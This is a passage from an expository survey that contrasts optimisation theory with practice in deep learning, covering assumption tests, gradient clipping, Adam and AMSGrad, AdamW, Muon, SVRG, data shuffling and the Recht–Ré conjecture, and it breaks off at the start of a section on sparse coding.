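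### Testing the assumptions directly

A proof's conclusion can hold even when an assumption fails, because the proof may use only one consequence of that assumption, and that consequence may still be true. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, therefore measured the quantities that proofs use. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. On each task they used both SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one, and AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. They also ran convex problems such as logistic regression to check the measurements.

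Proofs for convex functions rely on the sum of ∇F(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) over the run being at least as large as the sum of F(xₜ) − F(x*), where x* is the best point. One test used the end of an earlier run as x* and computed the ratio of the two sums. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. A ratio of 0.1, for example, makes the bound ten times worse. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 on BERT. On GPT-2 it was negative for both optimisers, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity, so the argument fails completely in both cases.

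The results for smoothness were no better. The measured smoothness constants were often between a thousand and a million, and they grew when the schedule lowered the step size, as expected from the edge of stability.

The most telling test examined the direction of the updates. Nearly every proof for smooth nonconvex functions attributes progress to steps that go downhill, which implies that the gradient at the new point should, on average, still point against the step just taken. The inner product of that gradient and the step, which the researchers called the update correlation, should therefore be negative. It was negative on the convex problems but positive on average in almost every deep learning run, even though the loss fell. The exception was GPT-2 on one text collection, where it became positive when the researchers shuffled the data. A positive value means that the typical step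 went past the lowest point along its direction, as a step between 1/L and 2/L does along the steep side of the valley.

None of the tested assumptions reliably explained the optimisers' performance, although a weakened form of the convex argument held on two tasks. A possible replacement requires no smoothness assumption. If the optimiser multiplies each update by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in the loss equals a measurable product of gradient and update. On GPT-2, this product closely tracked the actual change in loss.

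The quantity that theorists bound may also be part of the problem. Most nonconvex theorems bound the average length of the gradient. In the 2026 conference paper *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun show that adding momentum can worsen a method's worst case by this measure, even when the versions with and without momentum each use their best constant step size. This holds for SGD, a simplified relative of Adam, and Muon. In practice, however, momentum often speeds up training.

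### Gradient clipping and a measured assumption

Clipping, or capping the gradient's length, is a case where researchers measured first and chose the assumption afterwards. Practitioners used it on language models long before there was a good theory of its speed, and under a global L there is little for it to do. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, estimated the local curvature and the gradient length throughout the training of a recurrent language model and found that they rose and fell together. They turned this into a new condition:

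‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖

The left-hand side is the local curvature, which the condition allows to grow with the gradient. The function x⁴ meets the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, but it has no global L because its curvature, 12x², is unbounded. Gradient descent started at x = 10 diverges unless its fixed step is below 0.005. Any step below 50 would be safe near x = 0.1, so a fixed step small enough for the first few moves slows down the whole run. Clipping shortens only those first moves, so later ones can use a larger step.

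They prove that clipped gradient descent reaches a gradient of length ε in a number of steps that does not depend on M, the longest gradient at any point whose loss is no higher than at the start. In the worst case, even the best fixed step size needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to M. For example, if L₀ = L₁ = 1, the starting loss is 1 above the minimum, and ε = 0.01, clipping needs at most about 200,000 steps. With M at one million, a fixed step size needs at least 84 million steps on some function in the class. With M at 1,000, that lower bound falls to about 157,000, so the theorem no longer shows that clipping is faster. The proven benefit is therefore limited to bad starting points with very long gradients.

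The experimental results were broadly consistent with the theory. Clipping gave the fastest training on the language model, where it was already standard. On an image classifier, the link between curvature and gradient length was weak under the usual settings and appeared only with clipping and large steps. The researchers propose that a run without clipping has to use small steps and so never enters the regions of high curvature. Whether the assumption holds thus depends on the path the training method takes as much as on the problem itself.

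*Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) cites measurements in which L₀ is thousands of times smaller than the global L, which is why clipping allows much longer steps. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) shows that with proper clipping, L₁ adds a separate term to the bound on the number of steps instead of multiplying the main term. A condition related to (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, in which curvature grows with the loss instead of the gradient, gives a reason for warm-up. The loss and the curvature are both high at the start of training, so the steps should start small and then grow.

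These theorems still leave out part of what happens in training. In the 2019 proof for exact gradients, the loss falls at every step, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this does not happen when networks train at reasonable step sizes. The update correlation that Tran and colleagues measured also contradicts this style of proof. But researchers can keep improving an assumption by fitting it to data. Shulgin gives each layer of a network its own L₀ and L₁, and on training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model, this tracked the measured smoothness better than a single constant did. Shulgin also analyzes Muon, which approximates a compute-heavy matrix operation at every step, and shows that a cruder approximation requires a smaller step size. Experiments on NanoGPT confirmed that users should tune the step size and the accuracy of the approximation together.

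## Why did fixing Adam's convergence proof not give a better optimiser?

Adam has been the standard optimiser for neural networks for about a decade. Its inventors published it with a convergence proof, which turned out to contain an error. Other researchers then changed the method so that the proof worked, but most practitioners kept using the original.

### How Adam works

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. For one parameter w with gradient gₜ at step t, the update is

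mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how far back the averages reach, and their defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, correspond to roughly 10 and 1,000 steps. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, which m̂ and v̂ correct. At the first step, m is only 0.1g, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores g. The last line moves the parameter by α, 0.001 by default, times the ratio of the average gradient to its typical size. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

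The ratio is close to 1 or −1 when the gradient keeps the same sign, and close to zero when the sign keeps changing. So a parameter whose gradient is always 100 and one whose gradient is always 0.01 both move by about α per step. SGD would move the first 10,000 times further than the second.

Kingma and Ba stated their guarantee in terms of regret. At each step the method picks a point xₜ and is then given that step's loss function fₜ, much as each training step uses a new batch. Regret is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single point chosen in hindsight. They claimed that Adam's regret after T steps is at most of order √T, so the average regret per step falls to zero. The theorem assumes convex losses, bounded gradients, step sizes that shrink like 1/√t and a β₁ that decays towards zero. Kingma and Ba noted that it does not apply to neural networks, so even a correct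 proof would not have covered Adam's main use.

### The error and the counterexample

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the mistake. Their paper had already won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. The faulty proof adds up terms of the form

(√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁)(xₜ − x*)²

where x* is the best fixed point. It replaces every squared distance with the largest possible one, after which nearly everything in the brackets cancels. This works only if no bracket is negative, because a larger distance makes a negative term smaller, and the total is then no longer an upper bound. A bracket is negative whenever the effective step size αₜ/√vₜ grows. That never happens with SGD and a shrinking step size, but it can with Adam, because v falls again after a large gradient.

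The counterexample from Reddi and colleagues has one parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, where C is greater than 2. With C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best point is −1. They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. The table shows how far x moves once the running averages have settled, in multiples of the step size and ignoring the limits on x. Negative numbers mean x moves towards the best point.

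| Method | Slope 3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Adam, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| Adam, default β₁ and β₂ | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.52 |

With β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.9 and the slopes of −1 by about 1.3 and 1.0. The three resulting steps are similar in size, so the two steps toward +1 outweigh the one toward −1. So x ends up at +1, the worst point in the interval, and the average regret stays at about 2/3 per step however long the method runs.

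The default settings solve this problem, because with β₂ = 0.999 the average v hardly changes over three steps, so Adam divides all three slopes by nearly the same number. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for every fixed pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults, there is a problem on which Adam fails. In these problems the large slope is rarer, so v has time to shrink before the next one. In one of their tests, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 again went to +1.

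### AMSGrad

Their repair, AMSGrad, changes one line so that the update divides by the square root of the largest v so far, rather than the current v. This means the effective step size can never grow, so every bracket in the proof is at least zero. On the three-slope problem with β₂ = 0.1, AMSGrad divides every slope by about 2.9. The moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x goes to −1.

Reddi and colleagues compared Adam and AMSGrad on logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, tuning the step size and β₂ for both. AMSGrad reached a lower loss on logistic regression and did considerably better on CIFAR-10, including on test loss. They called the study preliminary, and they showed results only as curves from three modest models. Their network runs kept the step size and β₁ constant, but their theorem requires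 both to shrink, so the guarantee did not cover those runs.

Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026) write in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* that AMSGrad, which fixed Adam's convergence proof, has not displaced Adam, plausibly because its theoretical advantage does not consistently lead to better results. In the ICML tutorial, Mark Schmidt cites a 2020 benchmark in which newer methods in general failed to beat Adam consistently.

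The repair probably also makes steps too small for parameters whose gradients shrink during training. Suppose a parameter's gradient is about 1 early in training and later settles at 0.1. Adam's v adjusts, and the parameter moves by about α per step again. AMSGrad still divides by 1, so the parameter moves by only a tenth of α per step until the end of the run. A user can compensate with a larger α, but that also enlarges the steps for parameters whose gradients did not shrink.

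### Choosing the settings after the problem

Reddi's proof first fixes β₁ and β₂, then constructs a problem on which Adam does not converge with those values. Practitioners instead start with a problem and choose settings for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that this difference explains the conflict between theory and practice, first in a conference paper, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), and later in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026).

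Gradient descent can also be made to diverge by choosing a sufficiently curved function after fixing the step size, even though every function with a finite smoothness constant L has a step size that works. Zhang and colleagues similarly prove that unmodified Adam converges to points where the gradient is zero if β₁ < √β₂, β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and the gradients of all batches are also zero at those points. If the batch gradients are not all zero there, Adam reaches a neighbourhood of such points. The threshold rises with the number of batches in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger β₂.

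They also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is too small for the problem. To see whether this matters in practice, they trained networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂, using 50 values of each. When β₂ was large, the error was small for almost every β₁. In a region where both were small, the error was about 1.4 times as large.

This gives users a practical rule of raising β₂ when Adam trains badly, especially with small batches. The guarantee is still limited because it does not cover how good the final point is, and it assumes a global smoothness constant, which fits real networks poorly.

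*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) returns to Reddi's order and strengthens the negative result. It proves that for every β₁ and β₂ below 1 there is a three-step problem with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, for some small positive δ, on which Adam goes to the wrong end. Earlier proofs left out the case β₁ ≥ √β₂ and needed ever larger slopes as the settings approached 1. The paper also extends the result to random orderings of the slopes and to AdamW, Muon and several other optimisers.

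Their formulas also show that this example does little harm at normal settings. With the defaults, Adam goes wrong only if the large slope lies between 2 and about 2.00005. The average regret is two-thirds of the slope's excess over 2, or at most about 0.00004 per step. With β₂ = 0.95, which GPT-3 and Llama 2 used, the range extends to about 2.003. In both cases the slopes must almost cancel for Adam to fail, so the two ends of the interval are almost equally good.

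Heilman and Mohanty also dispute details of Zhang and colleagues' example of divergence. Its functions are discontinuous unless one constant equals 1, and the proof covers only that case. One of its conditions seems to require β₁ < √(1 − β₂), which would exclude the default settings. Heilman and Mohanty consider these problems fixable and suggest a replacement. The dispute does not affect the theorem that Adam converges when β₂ is large.

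They also cite a 2025 result by Dereich and colleagues that helps explain Adam's bias. On noisy quadratic problems with positive curvature in every direction, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. The slopes 3, −1 and −1 are asymmetric, so a method that shrinks large gradients more than small ones will distort their average.

### Why Adam often beats SGD

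One explanation of Adam's success is that it handles noisy gradients better than SGD. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying the batch size on a problem where Adam helps. Larger batches average out the noise, so if noise were the reason, Adam's lead over SGD should shrink as the batches grow. According to Schmidt's tutorial, Adam instead had no advantage with small batches, and its lead grew with the batch size. Adam therefore seems to help in the gradient-dominated phase of training.

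A comparison with sign descent, a simpler method, suggests why. Setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero reduces Adam to sign descent, whose update −α·g/|g| moves every parameter by exactly α against the sign of its gradient. With momentum added, sign descent behaves much like Adam when the gradients are exact.

In the valley from the first section, f(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²), gradient descent starting from a = b = 1 with a step size of 0.01 took about 460 steps to shrink b a hundredfold. Sign descent with α = 0.01 ignores how much gentler the slope along b is and lowers both a and b by 0.01 per step, so both reach 0.01 after 99 steps. However, sign descent with a constant step size gets no closer to the minimum than about α. The equal progress also depends on the steep and flat directions lining up with individual parameters. In a rotated valley, the moves in different parameters partly cancel.

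Language modelling has many flat directions of this kind because most words are rare. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 has a weight of 1/10,000 in the average loss, and the gradient for parameters that affect only that word is correspondingly small. SGD therefore learns the word very slowly. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which cancels the small weight if the batches are large enough to contain the word every time. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so slow progress on them keeps the total loss high.

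Adam usually beats SGD by a wide margin on language but not on image classification. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues tested whether this is because some words are much more common than others. When they made the labels of image datasets as unevenly distributed as words, Adam beat SGD there too. This is strong evidence because they changed only the suspected cause. The explanation does not exclude others, such as the older idea that Adam takes large steps on features that are usually zero but informative.

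If these explanations are right, Adam's benefit comes from evening out differences between parameters. The counterexamples concern a single parameter whose gradient changes over time. With β₂ close to 1, v changes slowly and the problem rarely matters, so fixing it can bring little improvement.

### AdamW and the demand for theory

AdamW, the version behind Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, changes how Adam handles weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small. Weight decay traditionally adds λw to the gradient, where λ sets its strength. In Adam, this term passes through the division by √v, so a parameter with large gradients shrinks less than one with small gradients. If √v is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, the decay is 100 times weaker for the parameter with the larger gradients. AdamW takes λw out of the gradient and shrinks the parameter directly:

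wₜ₊₁ = (1 − λα)wₜ − α m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

AdamW shrinks every parameter by the same fraction per step. Its motive was the empirical finding that regularisation was hurting Adam late in training. Schmidt reports that conferences rejected the paper three times. According to the final meta-review, earlier versions "suffered from a lack of theoretical justification", but tests by many other groups had established the improvement. Adam had come with a proof, although the proof was wrong and did not apply to neural networks.

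### Muon

Muon came out of speedruns, which are public attempts to train a model to a given quality in record time. Its developers tested ideas on NanoGPT and discussed them on Twitter. AI labs have since used it to train models with a trillion or more parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

Adam treats parameters as a long list, but most parameters of a network belong to matrices, each of which turns one layer's vector of numbers into the next. Muon updates a whole matrix W at a time. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, as Adam does, and then uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. This writes M as a set of directions, with the strength of each direction in Σ. Muon drops the strengths:

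W ← W − α UVᵀ

The update then has the same size in every singular direction of M. If M is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.01, the update is diagonal with entries 1 and 1. Computing the singular value decomposition exactly is slow, so implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

Theorists derive this update as steepest descent, which picks the change in W that lowers the loss most, judging by the slope, among all changes of a limited size. The choice depends on how one measures size.

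| Measure of the size of a change | Steepest descent update |
|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared entries (Frobenius norm) | Step along the negative gradient |
| Largest single entry | Sign descent |
| Largest factor by which the change can stretch a vector (operator norm) | Muon without momentum |

The operator norm is a natural choice for a network layer because it limits how much an update can change the layer's output for a given input. David Carlson and colleagues had already used this kind of descent in 2015 to train an older type of neural network. The derivation shows what Muon does, but not that the operator norm is the best choice for a given network.

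Most convergence proofs for Muon assume smoothness. Parshakova and colleagues asked whether it also converges on convex functions that may have kinks but whose slopes are bounded, the setting that inspired some of Adam's forerunners. They proved that it need not. Their example uses two diagonal entries of a matrix, x and y:

f(x, y) = c|x + y| + |x − y|

The minimum is at x = y = 0. On a function like this, Muon without momentum is the same as sign descent. Suppose c = 0.5 and the method starts at x = 1.5 and y = 0.5. The gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so the method lowers x and raises y by the same amount, which keeps x + y at 2. When x falls below y, the two signs swap, but x + y still doesn't change. The loss therefore cannot fall below 1 with any step sizes, unless x and y become exactly equal at some step. With momentum, failure from almost every starting point is proven only for β below 0.5,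 which is lower than the usual setting. For higher β, the proof covers only particular starting points and step sizes that never increase.

They then repaired Muon with error feedback, which stores the part of M that the update left out and adds it to the next step. The repaired method provably converges on these functions. They compared MuonMax, a variant that also scales its steps by the size of M, with and without error feedback. They gave each version 60 tuning trials on images and 30 on text.

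| Validation loss | Muon | MuonMax | MuonMax with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, 36 million parameters | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| Web text, 206 million parameters | 3.01 | 3.27 | 3.43 |

The repair made the loss worse on both tasks. Parshakova and colleagues compare this with AMSGrad and conclude that the worst case over convex functions with kinks is the wrong model for Muon. They suspect Muon's success depends on some form of smoothness.

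At least one theoretical prediction about Muon, Shulgin's link between the step size and the accuracy of the approximation to UVᵀ, has held up in experiments. Other theorists have worked out when a single Muon step lowers the loss more than a gradient step, but that doesn't settle which does better over a run of many thousands of steps. Worst-case analysis can even be misleading, as with Kim and Yun's result that momentum can worsen Muon's bound. For now, theory can help set Muon's hyperparameters, but choosing between Muon and AdamW for a new model still requires training with both.

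## Why did proven variance reduction fail where unproven shuffling worked?

Variance reduction, which corrects the noise in SGD's random gradients, has a strong theoretical guarantee but has rarely helped neural networks. Most implementations of SGD instead shuffle the examples before each pass through the data, a practice that had no theory behind it for decades.

### How SVRG removes the noise

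In 2013 Johnson and Zhang, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, proposed a method called stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG). Every so often it saves a copy s of the parameters, the snapshot, and computes the exact gradient ∇f(s) there, which takes one pass through all n examples. Each later step picks a random example i and updates

w ← w − α(∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(s) + ∇f(s))

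The difference ∇fᵢ(s) − ∇f(s) is the error of example i's gradient at the snapshot. SVRG subtracts it from the example's gradient at w, assuming the error there is similar. The snapshot errors average to zero over the examples, so the corrected gradient still equals the full gradient on average.

Two training examples with losses 1.5(w − 1)² and 0.5(w + 3)² show how SVRG removes the noise in SGD. Their gradients are 3w − 3 and w + 3, which average to the exact gradient 2w, so the minimum is at w = 0. There, SGD's gradient is still −3 or 3, so w keeps jumping unless the step size shrinks. SVRG's gradients are 3w − s and w + s, where s is the snapshot point, and each differs from the exact gradient by the distance between w and s. This error shrinks to 0 as w and s approach 0, so the step size can stay constant.

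But SVRG's noise grows with the distance from the snapshot. At w = 1, the SGD gradient differs from the full gradient by 2, so SVRG is noisier than SGD when the snapshot is more than 2 away from w.

### The guarantee

The theorem assumes that every fᵢ is convex with smoothness constant L and that f has curvature of at least μ everywhere. The ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number, which was 100 in the valley from the first section. After m steps from a snapshot, the expected gap between the loss and its minimum is at most the old gap times

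1/(μα(1 − 2Lα)m) + 2Lα/(1 − 2Lα)

With α = 0.1/L and m = 50κ, both terms equal ¼, so each round halves the gap. Each round uses n gradient evaluations for the snapshot and two per step. Reducing the gap to a fraction ε of its initial size therefore takes on the order of (n + κ) log(1/ε) evaluations. Full gradient descent takes about κ log(1/ε) steps with n evaluations each, or nκ log(1/ε) in total.

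For n = 1,000,000 and κ = 10,000, n + κ is about a million and nκ is ten billion. With the constants included, a round of SVRG has 500,000 steps and needs 2 million gradients. Making the gap a million times smaller takes 20 rounds, equivalent to 40 passes through the data. Full gradient descent with a step size of 1/L needs about 138,000 passes. An SGD step takes much less computation than a full gradient step, but SGD's worst-case error falls only like 1/T, so a millionfold improvement can take a million times as many steps.

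SVRG did help on the convex problems the theorem covers. Johnson and Zhang trained logistic regression on five datasets and compared SVRG with SGD, for which they had searched many step size schedules. The gap between SVRG's loss and the minimum fell exponentially, as predicted, and faster than SGD's. Logistic regression suits SVRG because its gradient on an example is a multiple of that example's features. This lets the program store only the multipliers from the snapshot pass instead of computing a second gradient at every step.

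The theorem assumes each new snapshot is chosen at random from the parameters of the last round, but the experiments used the latest parameters, so the random choice seems to be there only for the proof.

Mark Schmidt had worked on an earlier method, published in 2012, that had a similar rate and had to store information about every example's gradient. According to the ICML tutorial, results like these made Schmidt optimistic in 2015, before Adam turned out to work much better on neural networks.

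### What happened in deep networks

Johnson and Zhang also reported gains on networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, and called for tests on larger ones. Defazio and Bottou (2018) ran such tests on CIFAR-10 in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*. They measured the ratio of the variance of SVRG's gradients to that of SGD's. SVRG computes about three gradients for each one that SGD computes, so the ratio must be below ⅓ to make up for the extra computation.

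On LeNet, an old design with 62,000 parameters, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. On two modern networks, a ResNet with 1.7 million parameters and a DenseNet with 1.5 million, it increased the variance for most of each pass until the step size dropped at pass 150. Eight steps after a snapshot, the variance was about half of SGD's, but by 11 per cent of the way through a pass it was higher than SGD's.

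The large networks moved away from the snapshot too quickly. The DenseNet's parameters travelled much further from it than LeNet's did in the same number of steps, while the measured curvature was about the same. Once the snapshot is out of date, its errors are unrelated to the current ones, so subtracting them adds a second, equally large noise and the ratio rises to about 2. Taking snapshots often enough would keep the variance down, but Defazio and Bottou estimated that this would make training about ten times slower than SGD.

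Standard training techniques also break the assumption that the loss is an average of n fixed functions:

- Data augmentation crops and flips each image at random. If the snapshot pass used a different crop, its correction belongs to a different image. Defazio and Bottou stored the random choices and reused them.
- Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the averages of the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the others in its batch. It also keeps running averages for later use, and SVRG mixes values from the current and the old parameters into them, which made training diverge. Restoring the averages after each snapshot gradient fixed this.

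With both fixes in place the variance was still too high, so the main cause was drift from the snapshot.

The final results matched the variance measurements. SVRG was slightly faster than SGD on LeNet but slightly slower on the DenseNet and on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. SVRG reduced the variance more after the step size had dropped, so Defazio and Bottou also tried switching it on only late in training, but this did not improve test accuracy.

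Noise does limit the step size after the first few passes, and Defazio and Bottou cite experiments in which larger batches allowed steps up to 30 times longer. But the theorem is about reaching a precise minimum, when the snapshot and the parameters both end up close to it. A network's parameters change quickly during training, which usually stops long before they get that close. The snapshot is also a problem for language models, because its exact gradient takes a full pass over the data, and these models usually see most of their text only once or a few times.

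### Weaker corrections

SVRG may fail because its correction is too large. In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) multiplied the correction by a coefficient c. If the gradients at w and at the snapshot have the same variance and correlation ρ, the ratio of SVRG's gradient variance to that of plain SGD is 1 + c² − 2cρ. Standard SVRG sets c = 1, so the ratio is 2 − 2ρ and the noise increases whenever ρ is below one half. The best choice is c = ρ, which gives a ratio of 1 − ρ². In small test networks, they measured a best coefficient near 1 for logistic regression, about 0.6 with two layers and about 0.4 with four. The best coefficient also fell during training.

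At ρ = 0.4, standard SVRG raises the variance by 20 per cent, while the best coefficient lowers it by 16 per cent. Reaching the break-even ratio of ⅓ would require ρ above 0.8.

Computing the best coefficient at every step takes too much work, so Yin and colleagues started it at 0.5 or 0.75 and lowered it steadily to zero. On ImageNet they added both versions of SVRG to AdamW. These are the results for their two largest models, which have almost 90 million parameters each:

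| | AdamW | With SVRG | With damped SVRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, training loss | 2.817 | 3.309 | 2.806 |
| ViT-B, accuracy | 81.6% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, training loss | 2.644 | 3.113 | 2.642 |
| ConvNeXt-B, accuracy | 83.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |

Damping prevents the harm but barely improves AdamW's results on these models. On four smaller models it lowered training loss by 0.02 to 0.05 and changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.5 points. These small gains require roughly three times the gradient computation per pass.

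*MARS* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drops the snapshot. It compares the gradients of the same batch at the current parameters and at those of the previous step, so the reference point is never more than one step old. It also scales the correction down before passing the result to an optimiser such as AdamW. *MARS* reports beating AdamW by a large margin on GPT-2 models. *MARS-M* (2025) combines the idea with a version of Muon and reports steady but smaller gains. Both results come from the methods' own developers, and many earlier rivals of Adam also looked good in their first papers. Still, MARS removes the cause of failure that Defazio and Bottou identified, so it is more plausible than most.

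### Shuffling the data

Textbook SGD draws examples independently with replacement, so in n draws from n examples it misses about 37 per cent of them and repeats others. Random reshuffling puts the examples in a new random order for each pass and uses each exactly once. Lai and Lim (2020), in *Recht-Ré Noncommutative Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Conjecture is False*, note that shuffling is usually easier to program, and cite Léon Bottou's 2009 experiments, in which shuffling regularly beat independent draws. Defazio and Bottou also shuffled the data in their tests of SVRG.

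The two-example problem shows why shuffling helps. If w starts at the minimum and the step size is 0.01, the first example in a shuffled pass moves w away by 0.03 and the second moves it almost exactly back, so w ends at −0.0003 or 0.0009, depending on the order. Independent draws pick the same example twice half of the time, which leaves w about 0.06 from the minimum. In a long run, w is typically about 0.008 from the minimum at the end of a pass with shuffling and 0.15 without.

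This cancellation also makes the proof hard. The standard analysis of SGD assumes that the random gradient equals the true gradient on average, regardless of earlier draws. Independent draws guarantee this. In a shuffled pass, the current parameters depend on the examples used so far, and the next example has to come from the rest. With two examples, the first draw determines the second gradient, which differs from the true gradient by up to about 3 near the minimum. A proof has to show that such errors cancel over a whole pass while the parameters keep changing.

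### The Recht–Ré conjecture

In 2012 Benjamin Recht and Christopher Ré tried to settle with an inequality whether shuffling beats independent sampling. On a quadratic loss, a step on example i multiplies the current error by a matrix Aᵢ, so a run multiplies the error by a product of many such matrices. Shuffling is better if products of different matrices are smaller, on average, than products that may contain repeats. For two numbers, this is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. With factors 0.2 and 0.8, using each once gives 0.16, while two independent draws give 0.5² = 0.25 on average.

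Recht and Ré conjectured that the same holds for any n positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. For any m up to n, the average product of m different matrices should have a norm no larger than the norm of the average product over all sequences of m matrices, including those with repeats. The proof for numbers doesn't carry over, because AB and BA are usually different matrices.

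Lai and Lim proved the conjecture for products of two or three matrices and disproved it for five. They scaled the matrices so that their average is at most the identity. If the conjecture held, the sum of the products in all 120 possible orders would then have eigenvalues between −120 and 120. By solving a standard optimisation problem, they found that the true lower limit is about −144.6. Their method proves that counterexamples exist without producing any, but Christopher De Sa published a way to construct them in the same year.

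Zhong (2026), in *When the noncommutative AM-GM inequality holds*, proved that the inequality holds for m draws from n examples if n is at least 2⌈m/2⌉². The AI model GPT-6 Astra found most of the proof. With a million examples, the result covers the first 1,414 draws of a pass. For whole passes, Zhong cites another 2026 proof that covers matrices close to the identity, which correspond to very small step sizes.

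### The rates that theorists finally proved

Other researchers analysed shuffled SGD without the inequality. For smooth losses with curvature of at least μ, the error after K passes shrinks like 1/K² with shuffling and 1/K with independent draws, if K is large enough. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) credits this result to a 2019 paper by Nagaraj and colleagues. *Stochastic Learning under Random Reshuffling with Constant Step-sizes* (2018) shows that with shuffling and a constant step size α, the squared error settles at order α² instead of α, as in the two-example problem.

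Early proofs also required small steps, bounded gradients and many passes. *Random Reshuffling* (Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik, 2020) removed all three conditions for losses with curvature of at least μ. For convex losses in general, the step size still had to be below about 1/(nL), which is a million times smaller than the textbook step when there are a million examples. For models that can fit every example, the best bound for shuffling was also n times worse than the one for independent draws, although practitioners saw shuffling do better.

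Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, lifted the limit on the step size to 1/(6L), and an extended version, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, lifted it to 2/L. Up to constants, and for steps not too close to 2/L, the two bounds on the expected loss above the minimum are

independent draws: D²/(αnK) + ασ²

shuffling: D²/(αnK) + ασ² · min(1, αnL)

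Here D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and σ² is the variance of the gradients at the minimum. Shuffling is never worse, after any number of passes, but its bound is better only when α is below 1/(nL). At α = 0.1/L with a million examples, αnL is 100,000, so the minimum in the bound is 1 and the two bounds are the same. Liu also proves nearly matching lower bounds, so a sharper analysis of the same class of problems would not show a large advantage at practical step sizes. The gains practitioners see at those step sizes must come from their problems being easier than the worst case.

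The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. According to *On Seven Fundamental Optimization Challenges in Machine Learning*, no analysis as of 2021 guaranteed that shuffling beats even full gradient descent on nonconvex problems.

Shuffling could spread without a theorem because it adds no gradient computation and anyone could try it. SVRG has to cut the variance to a third just to make up for its extra gradient computation. Its theorem guaranteed a much larger reduction, but only for convex problems and runs that settle near their snapshots. Only measurements could show whether deep network training settles this way.

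## Why did simple heuristics beat the provable algorithms for sparse coding?

Sparse coding is the problem of finding a set of patterns such that each data point is a combination of only a few of them. It is easier to study than neural network training because theorists can define a correct answer exactly. From 2012 they published a series of algorithms that provably find that answer, but the simple heuristics that practitioners already used were faster, needed less data and gave better answers.

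### Two unknowns at once

Suppose we cut photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so that each patch is a list y of n = 256 numbers. Sparse coding assumes that

y = Ax

The matrix A is the dictionary. Its m columns, called atoms, are also patches, such as a short edge at some angle. The vector x holds m coefficients, at most k of them nonzero, so each patch combines at most k atoms. The task is to find A and every x from the samples y alone. Practitioners usually choose an overcomplete dictionary, meaning m is larger than n, because a wider choice of atoms lets each patch use fewer of them.

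The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the problem in 1996. On patches of natural images, their method found atoms that look like short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the brain's first visual area respond to. Moitra's 2015 lecture slides, *Simple, Efficient and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, contrast these atoms with the noisy, hard-to-interpret patterns from a singular value decomposition of such patches. Engineers later used learned dictionaries to denoise, compress and sharpen images.

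The usual score for a solution is

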